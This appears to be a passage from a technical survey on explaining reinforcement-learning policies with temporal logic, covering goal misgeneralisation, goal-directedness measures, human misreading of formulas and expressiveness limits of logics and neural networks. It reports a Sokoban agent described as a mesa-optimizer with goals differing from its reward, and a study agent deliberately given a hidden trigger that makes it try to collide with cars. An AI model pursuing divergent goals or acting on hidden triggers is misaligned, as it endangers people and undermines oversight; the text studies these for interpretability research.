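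Like a fitted formula, a probe may pick up a feature that merely accompanies the one the network uses. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that earlier probes for a similar Sokoban network had picked up such features, and identified 59 channels that directly store planned moves. Preventing these channels from carrying information between steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Editing the channels for box and agent movements changed the agent's next action as intended in 88.1% of cases.

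They also explained how the network chooses between plans, which the earlier *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) could not explain. The network extends paths forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, shortens those that meet obstacles and suppresses the weaker of two conflicting paths. This supports *F solved* because the targets themselves shape the plan. The formula would be in doubt if the paths led to some other feature that always appeared beside the targets in training.

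The mechanism also shows why a formula with a deadline could be misleading. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path channels do not record a route's length. The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because the two ends of a shorter route tend to meet sooner, and the researchers used this fact to make it choose the longer one. "Solve the puzzle quickly" could therefore fit the agent's usual behavior and its training reward, which included a penalty of 0.1 per step, without describing its aim. The researchers regard the network as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues its own goal through internal reasoning, with values that differ slightly from its training reward.

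### Agents without a single objective

The maze network has at least two tendencies, towards the cheese and towards the corner, and their influence depends on the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so *F cheese* is false in more than a quarter of these runs. *F(cheese ∨ corner)* is true in more runs, but it does not predict which place the agent will choose, and in some mazes the agent goes to neither.

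A conditional formula fits better. Mini and colleagues used the three distances between the cheese, the corner and the place where the routes separate to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese. Their predictions were right in 82.4% of mazes not used for fitting. If *favourable* is true at the start whenever this method predicts success, then *favourable ≡ F cheese* is true of 82.4% of runs. This formula describes when the agent gets the cheese, but it doesn't state an objective that the agent always has.

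An agent can have a second tendency that barely affects its success rate. Arghal and colleagues tested the language model GPT-OSS-20B in gridworlds where it had to reach a goal square. One set of grids contained a key that was useless because there was no door. The agent reached the goal in 98.9% of episodes, so *F goal* is an excellent fit. Yet it picked up the key in 17% of episodes, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one contained a useless key, the agent picked up the key in 67.3% of episodes.

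Evidence from inside the agent can also explain why it appears to depart from a goal. Arghal and colleagues trained probes to reconstruct the agent's internal map of the grid. The map was only roughly accurate, but the agent's actions were broadly consistent with it. A move away from the goal may therefore be sensible but based on a wrong location, in which case the agent still aims at the goal even though *F goal* ends up false.

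### Aims as the best description of behaviour

The discussion so far has treated an aim as something an agent has in addition to its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" instead holds that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. If he is right, a formula that predicts behaviour better than its rivals needs no further evidence to count as a statement of the agent's aim.

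CoinRun doesn't refute this view, because *F end* predicts the agent better than *F coin* once the coin moves. But it shows that the best description depends on the situations we want to predict. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. Their measure takes a possible goal, expressed as a utility function, and works in three steps:

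1. For each average utility that some policy can achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it.
2. Choose the one of these policies that best predicts the agent's actions.
3. Subtract the average log probability that random guessing gives to the actions from the average that the chosen policy gives them.

In their example, cheese is equally likely to be to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction has an average log probability of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50, and random guessing has ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options.

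The same calculation reproduces the CoinRun problem. Suppose the utility is 1 if a formula is true and 0 otherwise, and a mouse always goes right. If the cheese is always on the right, *F cheese* and *F right* both score 0.69. If the cheese is on each side equally often, *F right* still scores 0.69 but *F cheese* scores 0.

A goal that the agent cannot affect always scores zero, so the measure excludes formulas such as *G ¬vault*. However, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for *F cheese*, because perfect avoidance gets the same score as perfect pursuit. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving the score a negative sign when a policy does worse than random.

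*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates effort from ability by comparing an agent's performance on a given task with what it could achieve if it fully used its capabilities. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means random performance. A robot that often drops parcels because of a weak gripper could still score 1 for delivering them. The measure helps to interpret failures, but it requires a known task, so it does not show which of several goals an agent has.

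In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. A mouse that goes to some cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese or any food. In LTL, if b is true whenever a is, *F a* and *F(a ∧ b)* fit the behavior equally well, and an observer can always think of another b. Experiments can settle any one of these questions if a and b can be separated, but not all of them. Someone who only needs to know whether an agent follows the coin or runs to the end has just one such question to settle.

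Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that goals can be found inside networks, since different networks can pursue the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier given a network's weights could not identify which task the network had learned. This is a problem for any general goal detector, but less so for Mini and colleagues' edits, which rely on how one particular network represents cheese and need not work in any other.

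On Dennett's view, several descriptions of an agent's goals can be equally correct if they predict its behavior equally well. "Solve the puzzle quickly" could then be a correct statement of the Sokoban agent's aim in ordinary levels, even though the network does not record the length of a route. Someone who thinks aims are internal causes would reject that statement. Taufeeque and colleagues' experiment with the longer route matters on both views because the description gives the wrong prediction there.

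## Whether people understand the formulas

A formula that closely fits a policy doesn't explain it to someone who misreads the formula. Researchers who explain policies with temporal logic usually assume that people can read the results, and several features of the logic support this assumption. Every symbol has a fixed meaning, unlike an individual parameter of a neural network. Formulas can be short, and the meaning of a long one follows from the meanings of its parts. Formulas also translate into English by rule. For example, replacing G with "at every step" and F with "now or later" turns G(low → F docked) into "at every step, if the battery is low, then now or later the robot is docked".

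Even when a formula is correctly translated into English and every symbol is clear, the reader may still have to work out what the system does. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) quotes a formula that another research group's software learned from data. In English, it reads: either z is below 1.69 from step 470 to step 491 and v_y is at least 3.31 from step 473 to step 490, or z is not below 1.69 throughout the first period and y is below 10.54 at some step from 473 to 491.

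Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claim people can interpret temporal logic specifications. Three cited social science research in support, and none tested the claim on people.

### Judging what a specification guarantees

Siu and colleagues then ran such a test using signal temporal logic, which extends LTL with threshold propositions and time limits on its operators.

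Most of the study's 62 participants were members of the public, and some were specialists in formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. After a tutorial with practice questions, each participant judged 30 specifications for the blue team in a grid version of capture the flag in which the red players never moved. For each specification, participants chose one of three answers: every plan that satisfies it wins, at least one plan that satisfies it loses, or no plan can satisfy it.

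Average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would give 33%, but half of the specifications guaranteed a win, so someone who approved every one would have scored about 50%.

Participants usually approved valid specifications, but they also usually approved specifications that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. This habit is dangerous in safety work, where the check is meant to find the plan that fails.

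Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. The text version replaced every symbol with words, so unfamiliar notation is unlikely to be the main reason for the errors. Someone reading a formula in English still has to work out what follows from it.

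Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score slightly higher (rank correlation 0.28). The 13 most familiar participants were very confident, and about equally so whether their answers were right or wrong.

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether practice and feedback would help people understand the formulas. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications as either valid or invalid. The specifications were for an agent that had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. They used F and G but not U, although they contained between 43 and 97 symbols.

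One group simply answered. The other two groups had to draw example runs that were supposed to satisfy the specification, either three winning runs before approving it or one losing run before rejecting it. For one of these two groups, software checked each run and rejected any that did not satisfy the specification.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No example runs | 62% | 20 minutes |
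| Example runs without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Example runs with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the differences between groups were not significant. But with only about 15 people per group, the study could have missed a useful gain. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of drawing runs with feedback goes from 6 percentage points worse to 16 points better.

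The example runs people drew help explain the errors. In the group without feedback, 34% of the runs violated the specification. People who answered correctly were more likely to have drawn runs that satisfied the specification when it was valid, and less likely when it was invalid. Some people drew winning runs that satisfied the specification and approved it, although it also allowed a losing run. Others correctly rejected a specification, but because of a losing run that it ruled out.

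One participant used a better strategy, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and asking whether the specification would prevent it. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, or recruiting people who already do so at work, such as lawyers and compliance officers. They also suggest that software could use robustness to find runs that barely satisfy a specification and show them to the person checking the specification.

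### Which formulas people get wrong

Some of the difficulty in these two studies may have come from how long the specifications were. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested people's understanding of much shorter LTL formulas. They began the project after attending a talk on robot planning where neither the speaker nor the audience noticed a mistake in the introduction to LTL.

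Participants matched runs to formulas, described formulas in English and wrote formulas from English descriptions. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later repeated these tasks with beginners and with people learning or using LTLf (*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*). The table shows the share of wrong answers. The first two rows come from the 2022 study and the rest from the later one.

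| Group | Matching runs | Describing formulas | Writing formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class of 57 logic students | – | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | – | 15% | 28% |
| 22 students, LTLf, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| 18 students, LTLf, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| 24 respondents from an LTLf symposium | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| 31 beginners, before a lecture | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| 24 students from the same course, after the lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

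The questions differed between groups, so only large differences between rows mean much. But in every row with figures for all three tasks, people made the fewest mistakes when matching runs and the most when writing formulas.

Symposium respondents made more mistakes than the LTLf students, but the students had just attended a lecture on the subject, and the respondents had only 15 minutes for the survey. Training can work well, since the 2023 class answered 92% of the questions about ordinary LTL correctly after one lecture on it.

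The next table lists some common misreadings.

| Formula | Misreading | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|
| a U b | a holds until b, but b may never happen | b has to happen |
| a U b | a stops holding when b happens | a may continue to hold |
| a → X X X a | whenever a holds, it holds again three steps later | this applies only if a holds at step 0 |
| X X X a | a holds at each of the next three steps | a holds three steps from now |
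| F(a ∧ X G ¬a) | a holds exactly once | a holds at least once and eventually stops for good |

In the 2022 study, half of the logic students confused U with weak until when describing formulas, and so did two of the researchers. When writing formulas, people most often left out a G. For "whenever the light is on, it is off at the next step", they might write on → X ¬on, which applies only to the first step. This mistake is easy to make because the English sentence "if the light is on, it goes off" usually describes a general rule.

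The last row of the table matters for describing agents because "exactly once" is a natural requirement for a task. In the later study, 14 people wrote this formula or an equivalent for "red is on exactly once". They seem to have read F as picking out the first step at which red is on. But F can pick out the last such step, so the formula allows red to be on at any number of earlier steps. On infinite runs, a correct version is (¬red) U (red ∧ X G ¬red).

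Even the 2022 paper by Greenman and colleagues contains an error about U. They describe (G red) U (¬red), which several participants wrote, as impossible to satisfy. But the formula is true of any run that starts with the light off, because G red then doesn't have to hold at any step.

People also make mistakes about the length of a run when they read LTLf formulas. Four people said that red ∧ ¬X blue requires a second step that is not blue. With strong next, the formula is also true of a one-step run in which red holds. Seven others thought that G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red)) requires a run of at least three steps. No finite run in which red ever holds can satisfy it, because each red step requires another red step two steps later. A run in which red never holds satisfies it at any length.

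The opposite error was to treat an infinite run as if it had a last step. Six students wrote F G green for "green is on in the final state" in ordinary LTL, where no formula can express this because there is no final state.

### One run or every permitted run

To check whether a run satisfies a formula, a reader can work backwards from the last step and fill in one truth value at a time, which is tedious but mechanical. To judge what a formula guarantees, the reader has to consider runs that nobody has written down. With four propositions and six steps, there are 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) sequences of labels, and the reader also has to know which of them can occur in the environment.

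Finding several winning runs is not enough to approve a specification, because a single losing run is enough to reject it. People who imagine only a few typical runs will therefore tend to approve too many specifications, as they did in the first capture-the-flag study. For example, someone who pictures a careful robot may forget that F(delivered ∧ ¬hazard) requires safety only at the moment of delivery.

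Part of this bias may also affect single runs. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the matching data from the 2022 LTL study, in which each question had two possible answers. Participants were right much more often than wrong, except in one group's answers about runs that violated the formula, where the difference was not significant.

Explanations of trained policies usually require the harder task. Someone who reads F goal ∧ G ¬hazard as a description of a robot wants to know what the robot will do next time, and no recorded run can show that. But this formula is far shorter than those in the two capture-the-flag studies, so people may understand it better than the accuracy figures from those studies suggest. A fair test would ask people to predict a policy's behaviour in new situations from short formulas inferred from that policy.

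Software can do part of the work by checking whether one formula implies another. But someone first has to write the desired outcome as a formula, and people make the most mistakes when writing formulas.

### Patterns, tutors and translation

Specification patterns are ready-made formulas with blanks, which reduce the need to write formulas from scratch. A precedence pattern, for instance, supplies (¬b) W a, and the user chooses a and b. Dwyer and colleagues published a well-known collection in 1999, based on examples from industry and research. Menghi and colleagues later derived patterns for robot missions from hundreds of natural-language specifications. One describes visiting places in a strict order, and the 2022 LTL study suggests that this pattern would help people who misread F as picking out the first suitable step.

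Czepa and Zdun (2020) tested how well people understood patterns, LTL and a third language. Greenman and colleagues note that such comparisons do not focus on why learners struggle with LTL. Patterns can prevent errors in building a formula, but users still need to choose the right pattern and understand what it does not specify.

Tutoring tools try to correct these misreadings. The later of the two LTL studies introduced an interactive one, the LTL Tutor. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) builds on the catalogue of errors from both studies. One of its examples contrasts a reading of x U y in which x may stay true when y becomes true with one in which x must become false.

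People can learn what U means from a tool and still not foresee every run that a formula permits. The experts in the first capture-the-flag study presumably knew what the operators meant, but they judged specifications badly. Siu and colleagues cite earlier research on Z, another specification language, in which years of experience predicted correct interpretation better than the type of training did.

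With translation software, people can avoid writing formulas themselves. Cosler and colleagues' nl2spec (2023) uses large language models to translate English into temporal logic and lets the user revise the translation interactively. But someone still has to check the resulting formula, and even the researchers in the 2022 study described formulas incorrectly 15% of the time.

English can also be ambiguous in ways that a better translator cannot resolve. "Blue will turn on" could mean F blue or ¬blue ∧ F blue, which also requires blue to be off at first. Greenman and colleagues expected the first formula but accepted the second as a reasonable reading. A test that compares a translator's output with a single reference formula would mark the other reading wrong. The translator also needs to know whether runs are finite, since "green is on at the end" can be written as a formula only if they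 are.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) proposes a way to find an LTLf formula without asking the user to write one. The user labels individual runs as acceptable or unacceptable, which suits people better than writing formulas, and answers questions in plain language when able. Each label eliminates every candidate formula that disagrees with it, so the method can start with millions of candidates. The resulting formula expresses what the user wants and does not explain a trained policy, but software can check the policy's runs against it.

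### Showing the status of a rule at each step

Brindise, Posada-Moreno and colleagues (2024), in *Pointwise-in-Time Diagnostics for Reinforcement Learning During Training and Runtime*, label each rule as active, satisfied, inactive or violated at every step of a run. In the delivery robot's run, the battery first runs low at step 1 and the robot docks at step 3. Counted from step 1, the rule F docked is active at steps 1 and 2, satisfied at step 3 and inactive afterwards. If the robot never docked, the rule would be violated at every step from step 1. The method can therefore assign these labels only once the run is complete.

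A user can pick any step and see the status of a rule and its parts, in as much detail as they choose. They can then answer a question such as "was the robot still supposed to dock here?" without a long backwards calculation.

Brindise and colleagues used the method to follow an agent through training in a gridworld, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a treasure chest. They looked at the rule G(key → F open_door) in 25 episodes from each of two stages of training. At the earlier stage, the agent usually picked up the key but opened the door in only one episode. Twenty training iterations later, it did both in 11 episodes.

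The step-by-step record also explained why, at one point in training, the agent seemed on average to reach the treasure sooner than it opened the door blocking the way to it. The agent reached the treasure in only two of 100 episodes, both times fairly early, while the average for the door included many slow episodes.

Both of the paper's experiments test agents and have no human participants. The method would help people match runs to formulas, the task on which they already make the fewest mistakes. It would not show them what the agent does in runs they haven't seen.

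### Asking an agent's recordings questions

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets people search recordings of an agent with temporal questions. The user uses drop-down menus to describe how a video clip should start and end, and can add a constraint on what happens in between. The system turns these choices into an LTLf formula and shows matching clips.

In one example, an agent drives on a four-lane road. A user might ask for clips in which it starts in lane 1 behind another car, stops being behind a car at some point, and ends in lane 4. The formula is (lane1 ∧ behind) ∧ F ¬behind ∧ F G lane4. Because clips are finite, F G lane4 means that the agent is in lane 4 at the last step.

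Amitai and colleagues developed the menus through pilot studies. They first let people ask questions freely, but many requests were too vague to use, such as "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log". People wrote clearer questions when they had to specify a start, an end and any forbidden actions. Drop-down menus then removed the need to write anything.

Amitai and colleagues ran two user studies of the system. In the first, they recruited 40 people without specialist knowledge and gave them about ten minutes of training. Participants matched clips to questions and translated between questions and ordinary English. Each of the six test items had four possible answers, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. Accuracy was about 90% on four items and above chance on all six.

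About 90% of the wrong answers came from confusing "behind" with "in front of", or from misunderstanding or ignoring the constraint on what happens during the clip. The constraint is the part that requires participants to think about the whole sequence rather than just its start and end, so good overall scores may hide a weakness in temporal reasoning.

In the second study, 13 graduate students looked for a fault that the researchers had built into the driving agent. The agent drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, and then began trying to collide with other cars. After watching two videos, each student guessed what triggered the change. Eight students then used *ASQ-IT* to test and revise their guesses, and the other five used HIGHLIGHTS, which selects important clips automatically. The maximum score was 3.

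| System | Average score before | Average score after | Students who gave the exact trigger as their final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ASQ-IT* | 1.0 | 1.9 | 4 of 8 |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1 of 5 |

The change in scores favours *ASQ-IT*, but its users also started with worse guesses and so had more room to improve. The final scores differ by only half a point, which is weak evidence with so few students. The recorded sessions give better support for interactive questions. *ASQ-IT* users could search for clips that might contradict their guesses, and six of the eight revised theirs. HIGHLIGHTS users complained that they could not find the clips they needed.

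These results show that people can use a restricted part of LTLf when menus hide the symbols, but participants never had to read a formula. The system also shows only clips that match the question, so a user cannot ask the agent to attempt something and watch it fail. One student misunderstood this limitation. To test G ¬collision, the user has to search for a collision. If none appears, the formula holds in the recorded runs but might still fail in others.

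### Comparing a policy with alternatives

Another way to explain a policy is to show how the agent would behave if it also followed a user's preferences. In *Generating Explainable Counterfactual Policies through Temporal Logic Queries*, Lequen, Legrand-Lixon and Saulières let users write these preferences in LTLf. An algorithm learns a range of policies that balance the preferences against staying close to the original policy. It gives a reward of 1 for each action that matches the original and −5 for each that does not.

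In one gridworld, the original agent takes the shortest route to its goal, and that route runs beside cliffs. The user asks for F treasure and G safe, where *safe* means that the agent is not next to a cliff. The algorithm returns the original policy, one alternative for each preference and another that satisfies both. In a second gridworld, the treasure is next to a cliff, so no returned policy satisfies both preferences. The user can see from the set of policies that the two preferences conflict.

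In another test, a waiter leaves both tables dirty before clearing either. When the user asks that the tables never both be dirty at the same time, the algorithm finds a policy that meets this condition and finishes two steps sooner than the original.

The alternatives show some consequences of a formula directly, so users have less to imagine. But users still have to write the formula, and even specialists make mistakes. For a rule against two unsafe steps in a row, the paper prints G(¬safe ∧ X ¬safe), which requires every step to be unsafe. The correct formula is G ¬(¬safe ∧ X ¬safe).

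Lequen and colleagues also point out that people may use "always" for a strict rule or for something the agent should do as often as possible. The agent could act very differently under these two meanings, and a correctly written G b expresses only the first. The researchers tested their method on small gridworlds without human participants, so they measured how well the algorithm finds alternative policies, not how much people learn from them. Menus like those in *ASQ-IT* could help users state their preferences but would also limit which ones they could express.

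## What a formula cannot say about a single run

Logicians know exactly which patterns LTL can express. It can describe complicated orderings of events, but it has no formula for some simple patterns, such as "the robot checks its brakes at every second step".

### First-order logic and star-free languages

First-order logic describes a run using variables that stand for steps. Its basic statements are "p holds at step x" and "step x comes before step y". It combines them with "not", "and", "or", "there is a step x" and "for every step x". In this language, (¬delivered) U docked becomes "there is a step x at which the robot is docked, and at every step y before x the parcel is not delivered".

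In 1968, Kamp proved that a temporal logic with "until" and its past-time counterpart "since" can express everything first-order logic can about a sequence. *A Proof of Kamp's theorem* (2014) gives a simple proof. Gabbay, Pnueli, Shelah and Stavi showed in 1980 that "until" alone is enough for formulas evaluated at the start of a run, if it considers only later steps. The "until" of ordinary LTL also counts the present step, but adding the next-step operator X gives LTL the same expressive power. LTL and first-order logic therefore describe the same sets of runs.

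Neither linear temporal logic nor first-order logic has variables for sets of steps. With them, one could say that some set contains step 0 and every second step after it, and that the robot checks its brakes at each step in the set. This stronger language is called monadic second-order logic, and on finite runs it describes exactly what finite automata can recognise.

For finite runs, De Giacomo and Vardi also describe the limits of LTLf using regular expressions, which build sets of runs by choice, succession and repetition. LTLf can define the same sets of runs as the star-free expressions, which have no repetition operator but can specify every run outside a given set. This often makes repetition unnecessary. For instance, G ¬hazard describes every run except those consisting of anything, then a hazard, then anything.

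The repeating pattern "dock, deliver, dock, deliver" is star-free if the robot does exactly one of the two at each step, because the matching runs are those that start with docking, end with a delivery and never have the same event twice in a row. If the robot can do both at the same step, no LTLf formula expresses the pattern. A run in which both happen at every step fits the pattern exactly when its length is even, and LTLf cannot express even length.

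### Why "every second step" has no formula

Wolper (1983), in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, proved that no LTL formula expresses "p holds at every even step". The property requires p at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and allows anything at odd steps. The requirement that a program check some condition every n steps, with checks at other times allowed, is a property of this kind.

Two plausible formulas for "p holds at every even step" are too strong. The first, p ∧ G(p → X ¬p) ∧ G(¬p → X p), requires strict alternation. As Wolper points out, it is false of a run in which p always holds, although that run has p at every even step. The second, p ∧ G(p → X X p), requires p at steps 3, 5, 7 and so on if p happens to hold at step 1.

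Every other attempt fails too. Let rᵢ be the infinite run in which p holds everywhere except at step i. This run has the property exactly when i is odd. Wolper proves that a formula containing n X operators has the same truth value on every rᵢ with i > n. For example, a formula with three X operators cannot distinguish r₄ from r₅, although only r₅ has the property.

The proof builds up the formula from its parts:

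- The proposition p is true at the start of all these runs.
- If the truth values of φ and ψ do not depend on i, neither do those of ¬φ, φ ∧ ψ and φ ∨ ψ.
- For X φ, moving one step along rᵢ leaves the run rᵢ₋₁. Since φ contains one X fewer, its truth value is the same on all the runs that can result.
- For φ U ψ, we already know that φ and ψ each have a fixed truth value on all runs rᵢ with i > n. If ψ is true, the whole formula is true. If both are false, it is false. If only φ is true, the answer for rᵢ is the same as for rᵢ₋₁, and so on down to rₙ, so it is again the same for every i.

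F and G need no separate treatment because they can be defined using U. The same argument works for finite runs in which every step has the same label, with the length of the run in place of i. This is why LTLf cannot express that a run has even length.

Wolper considers several fixes. If the labels include a proposition *even* that is true at exactly the even steps, G(even → p) is enough. The logic can also let a formula introduce such a proposition itself, with a quantifier meaning "there is a way of assigning truth values to q such that". But the time needed to decide satisfiability can then grow faster than any fixed stack of exponentials. Wolper instead adds operators defined by simple grammars. One of them requires its two arguments to hold at alternate steps, starting with the first, so applying it to p and "true" requires p at every even step. Satisfiability remains PSPACE-complete,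 as it is for LTL, so deciding it takes only memory polynomial in the formula's length.

For finite runs, De Giacomo and Vardi propose linear dynamic logic (LDLf), which puts regular expressions inside temporal operators. The formula [ρ]φ means that φ holds at the end of every stretch of the run that starts now and matches ρ. "p at every even step" is written [(true; true)*]p, where the semicolon means "followed by" and the star means "repeated any number of times". LDLf has the full power of finite automata, and its satisfiability problem is also PSPACE-complete. *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (Smith and Vardi, 2021) confirms this complexity for both logics. However, readers of LDLf have to understand regular expressions as well as temporal operators, and a search for explanations has more candidates to consider.

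### Counting visits, parity and balance

LTL can count up to a fixed number. "The robot is docked at three or more steps" is

F(docked ∧ X F(docked ∧ X F docked))

A robot that stays at the dock for three steps satisfies this formula with a single visit. To require three separate visits, the formula has to mention the departures too:

F(docked ∧ F(¬docked ∧ F(docked ∧ F(¬docked ∧ F docked))))

The negation of this formula means "at most two visits". Larger numbers never require a new operator.

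No LTLf formula expresses "the robot makes an even number of deliveries." On runs with a delivery at every step, such a formula would be true exactly when the run has even length, which LTLf cannot express. A two-state automaton can still check whether the number of deliveries is even by changing state at every delivery.

No finite automaton can check whether a run has as many pickups as deliveries. Suppose an automaton has k states and reads runs that begin with 0, 1, 2, …, k pickups. Two of these beginnings, with different numbers of pickups, m and n, must leave it in the same state. If m deliveries then follow in each run, the automaton accepts both runs or rejects both, although only the first is balanced. LDLf cannot express this property either, since it can express only properties that finite automata can recognize.

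*On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (Alsmann, Noori and Lange, 2026) uses an extension of LTLf that can compare counts. If #p is the number of steps so far at which p holds, then pickups and deliveries balance over a run when #pickup − #delivery = 0 at its end. Checking this takes memory that grows with the run, because a counter needs about log₂ n bits after n steps.

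The problem is easier when the robot's load is limited. If the robot never carries more than two parcels and deliveries never outnumber pickups, an automaton only has to track a load of 0, 1 or 2, and a formula can express the requirement.

| Property of a finite run | LTLf | Finite automaton |
|---|---|---|
| at least three visits to the dock | yes | yes |
| every pickup has a delivery, with at most two parcels on board | yes | yes |
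| brake check at every even step | no | yes |
| an even number of deliveries | no | yes |
| as many pickups as deliveries | no | no |

### When episodes have a maximum length

All the negative results in the table depend on runs of unlimited length. If an episode has at most T steps, there are only finitely many possible label sequences, so joining descriptions of the permitted ones with "or" gives a formula for any property of labelled runs, and only the formula's size matters.

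The formula for "p at every even step" is a manageable size. It can be written as p ∧ N N(p ∧ N N(p ∧ …)), where N is weak next, and needs only one p for every two steps. For episodes of up to 1,000 steps, it contains 500 p's and 998 N's.

The formula for parity grows faster. In runs of exactly 1,024 steps, listing the sequences with an even number of deliveries would take 2¹⁰²³ descriptions, even if *delivered* were the only proposition. A shorter formula divides the run in half, since the total is even if both halves have an even number of deliveries or both have an odd number. Each division requires four formulas about runs half as long, so after ten divisions the result contains 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 occurrences of *delivered*, while the automaton still has two states.

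Most properties have no short formula. The delivery robot's 2²⁴ possible runs of six steps have 2 to the power of 16,777,216 properties. Formulas are built from only ten symbols, so there are far fewer formulas of up to five million symbols than properties, and nearly every property needs a longer formula. Nearly all of these properties are arbitrary lists of runs that nobody would want to describe, but a trained policy's behaviour is not guaranteed to be among the few with a short formula.

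### Which patterns neural networks can track

A recurrent network carries numbers from one step to the next, so it can easily track even and odd steps. It only needs to store two numbers that start as 1 and 0 and swap places at every step. A policy with this memory could check its brakes at every even step, and at odd steps only when the road looks icy. No LTL formula about brake checks alone can express the condition that the brakes are checked at every even step, for runs of any length.

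Alsmann and colleagues study state space models, a family of recurrent networks proposed as an alternative to transformers, the usual architecture of language models. In one type, the same matrix updates the memory at every step and can swap stored numbers. In another, the current input determines how much of each stored number the network keeps, but the numbers cannot swap. With a fixed number of bits for each stored number, networks of the second type can recognise every property that LTLf can express, but they cannot distinguish even from odd lengths, because their output eventually settles when the same input keeps repeating.

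Transformers have no such running memory. They process a sequence of symbols, called tokens, in layers, and a mechanism called attention lets each position collect information from others. Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023) prove in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* that one idealised kind of transformer recognises exactly the sets of sequences that LTL can define. In this kind, each attention head, the unit that collects the information, draws on a single position. Masking is strict, which means that a position can draw only on positions to one side of it and never on itself. The transformer also has no position embeddings, which are numbers that encode each token's place in the sequence.

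Without strict masking, the transformer cannot detect when a token repeats. With suitable position embeddings, it can recognise even length but still not parity. When heads attend only to earlier positions and break ties by choosing the most recent, a transformer with k attention layers can recognise exactly what formulas with "since" operators nested up to k deep can express.

Real transformers use soft attention, which takes a weighted average over many positions. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, study soft attention with fixed-precision numbers, strict masking and no position information. Such transformers can express exactly the properties definable in a much smaller logic, whose only temporal operator is P, "at some earlier position". A property is definable in this logic exactly when its smallest automaton never returns to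 a state after leaving it.

If we treat each label as a token, we can apply this condition to formulas about the delivery robot. F delivered ∧ G ¬hazard and (¬delivered) U docked both meet it. G(low → F docked) does not, because its automaton moves to a waiting state whenever the battery runs low and returns when the robot docks. G F delivered, which on a finite run means that *delivered* holds at the last step, also fails. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) likewise notes that the fragment cannot express "the last symbol is a".

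Li and Cotterell also trained transformers of this kind on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. For each of the five tasks within the small logic, at least one of 15 training runs reached 100% accuracy. Outside that logic, the best run reached only 64.8% for recognising the last symbol and 52.1% for parity. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, reached 100% on every task, so the training data were sufficient.

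A later paper, *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (Li and Cotterell, 2026), adds attention heads that see only the previous position. These heads add the operator Y, "at the previous step", and allow the network to recognise the last symbol. By the paper's criterion, the network still cannot recognise G(low → F docked) if there can be steps at which the robot is undocked and the battery is not low.

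The table summarises these results. "At least" means that the network may also recognise other properties.

| Network | Main assumptions | Properties it can recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, hard attention | strict masking, no position information | exactly those of LTL |
| Transformer, soft attention | the same, with fixed precision | exactly those of LTL with only P |
| The same, with some heads limited to the previous position | the same | exactly those of LTL with only P and Y |
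| State space model, input-controlled memory | fixed precision | at least those of LTL, but not even length |
| State space model, same update at every step | fixed precision | at least those of P and Y with tests such as "this step is even" |

What a transformer can compute depends on the assumptions made about it. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) cites constructions in which soft-attention transformers compute parity using fast-growing position encodings. In Li and Cotterell's 2026 experiments, however, two common encodings did not make up for missing local attention and often reduced performance. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, point out that transformers become strictly more powerful when they can write intermediate text and read it back. A language-model agent could, for instance, write "even" or "odd"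 after every delivery.

These theorems concern the sequences that a network accepts as input, while an explanation concerns the runs that a policy and its environment produce together. LTL may therefore be unable to explain a policy built from a suitable transformer, because the environment can provide memory that the network lacks. Suppose a lamp flashes at every even step, and a policy with no memory checks the brakes whenever it sees the flash or the road looks icy. If *flash* is not among the propositions, the runs have the pattern that Wolper proved LTL cannot express.

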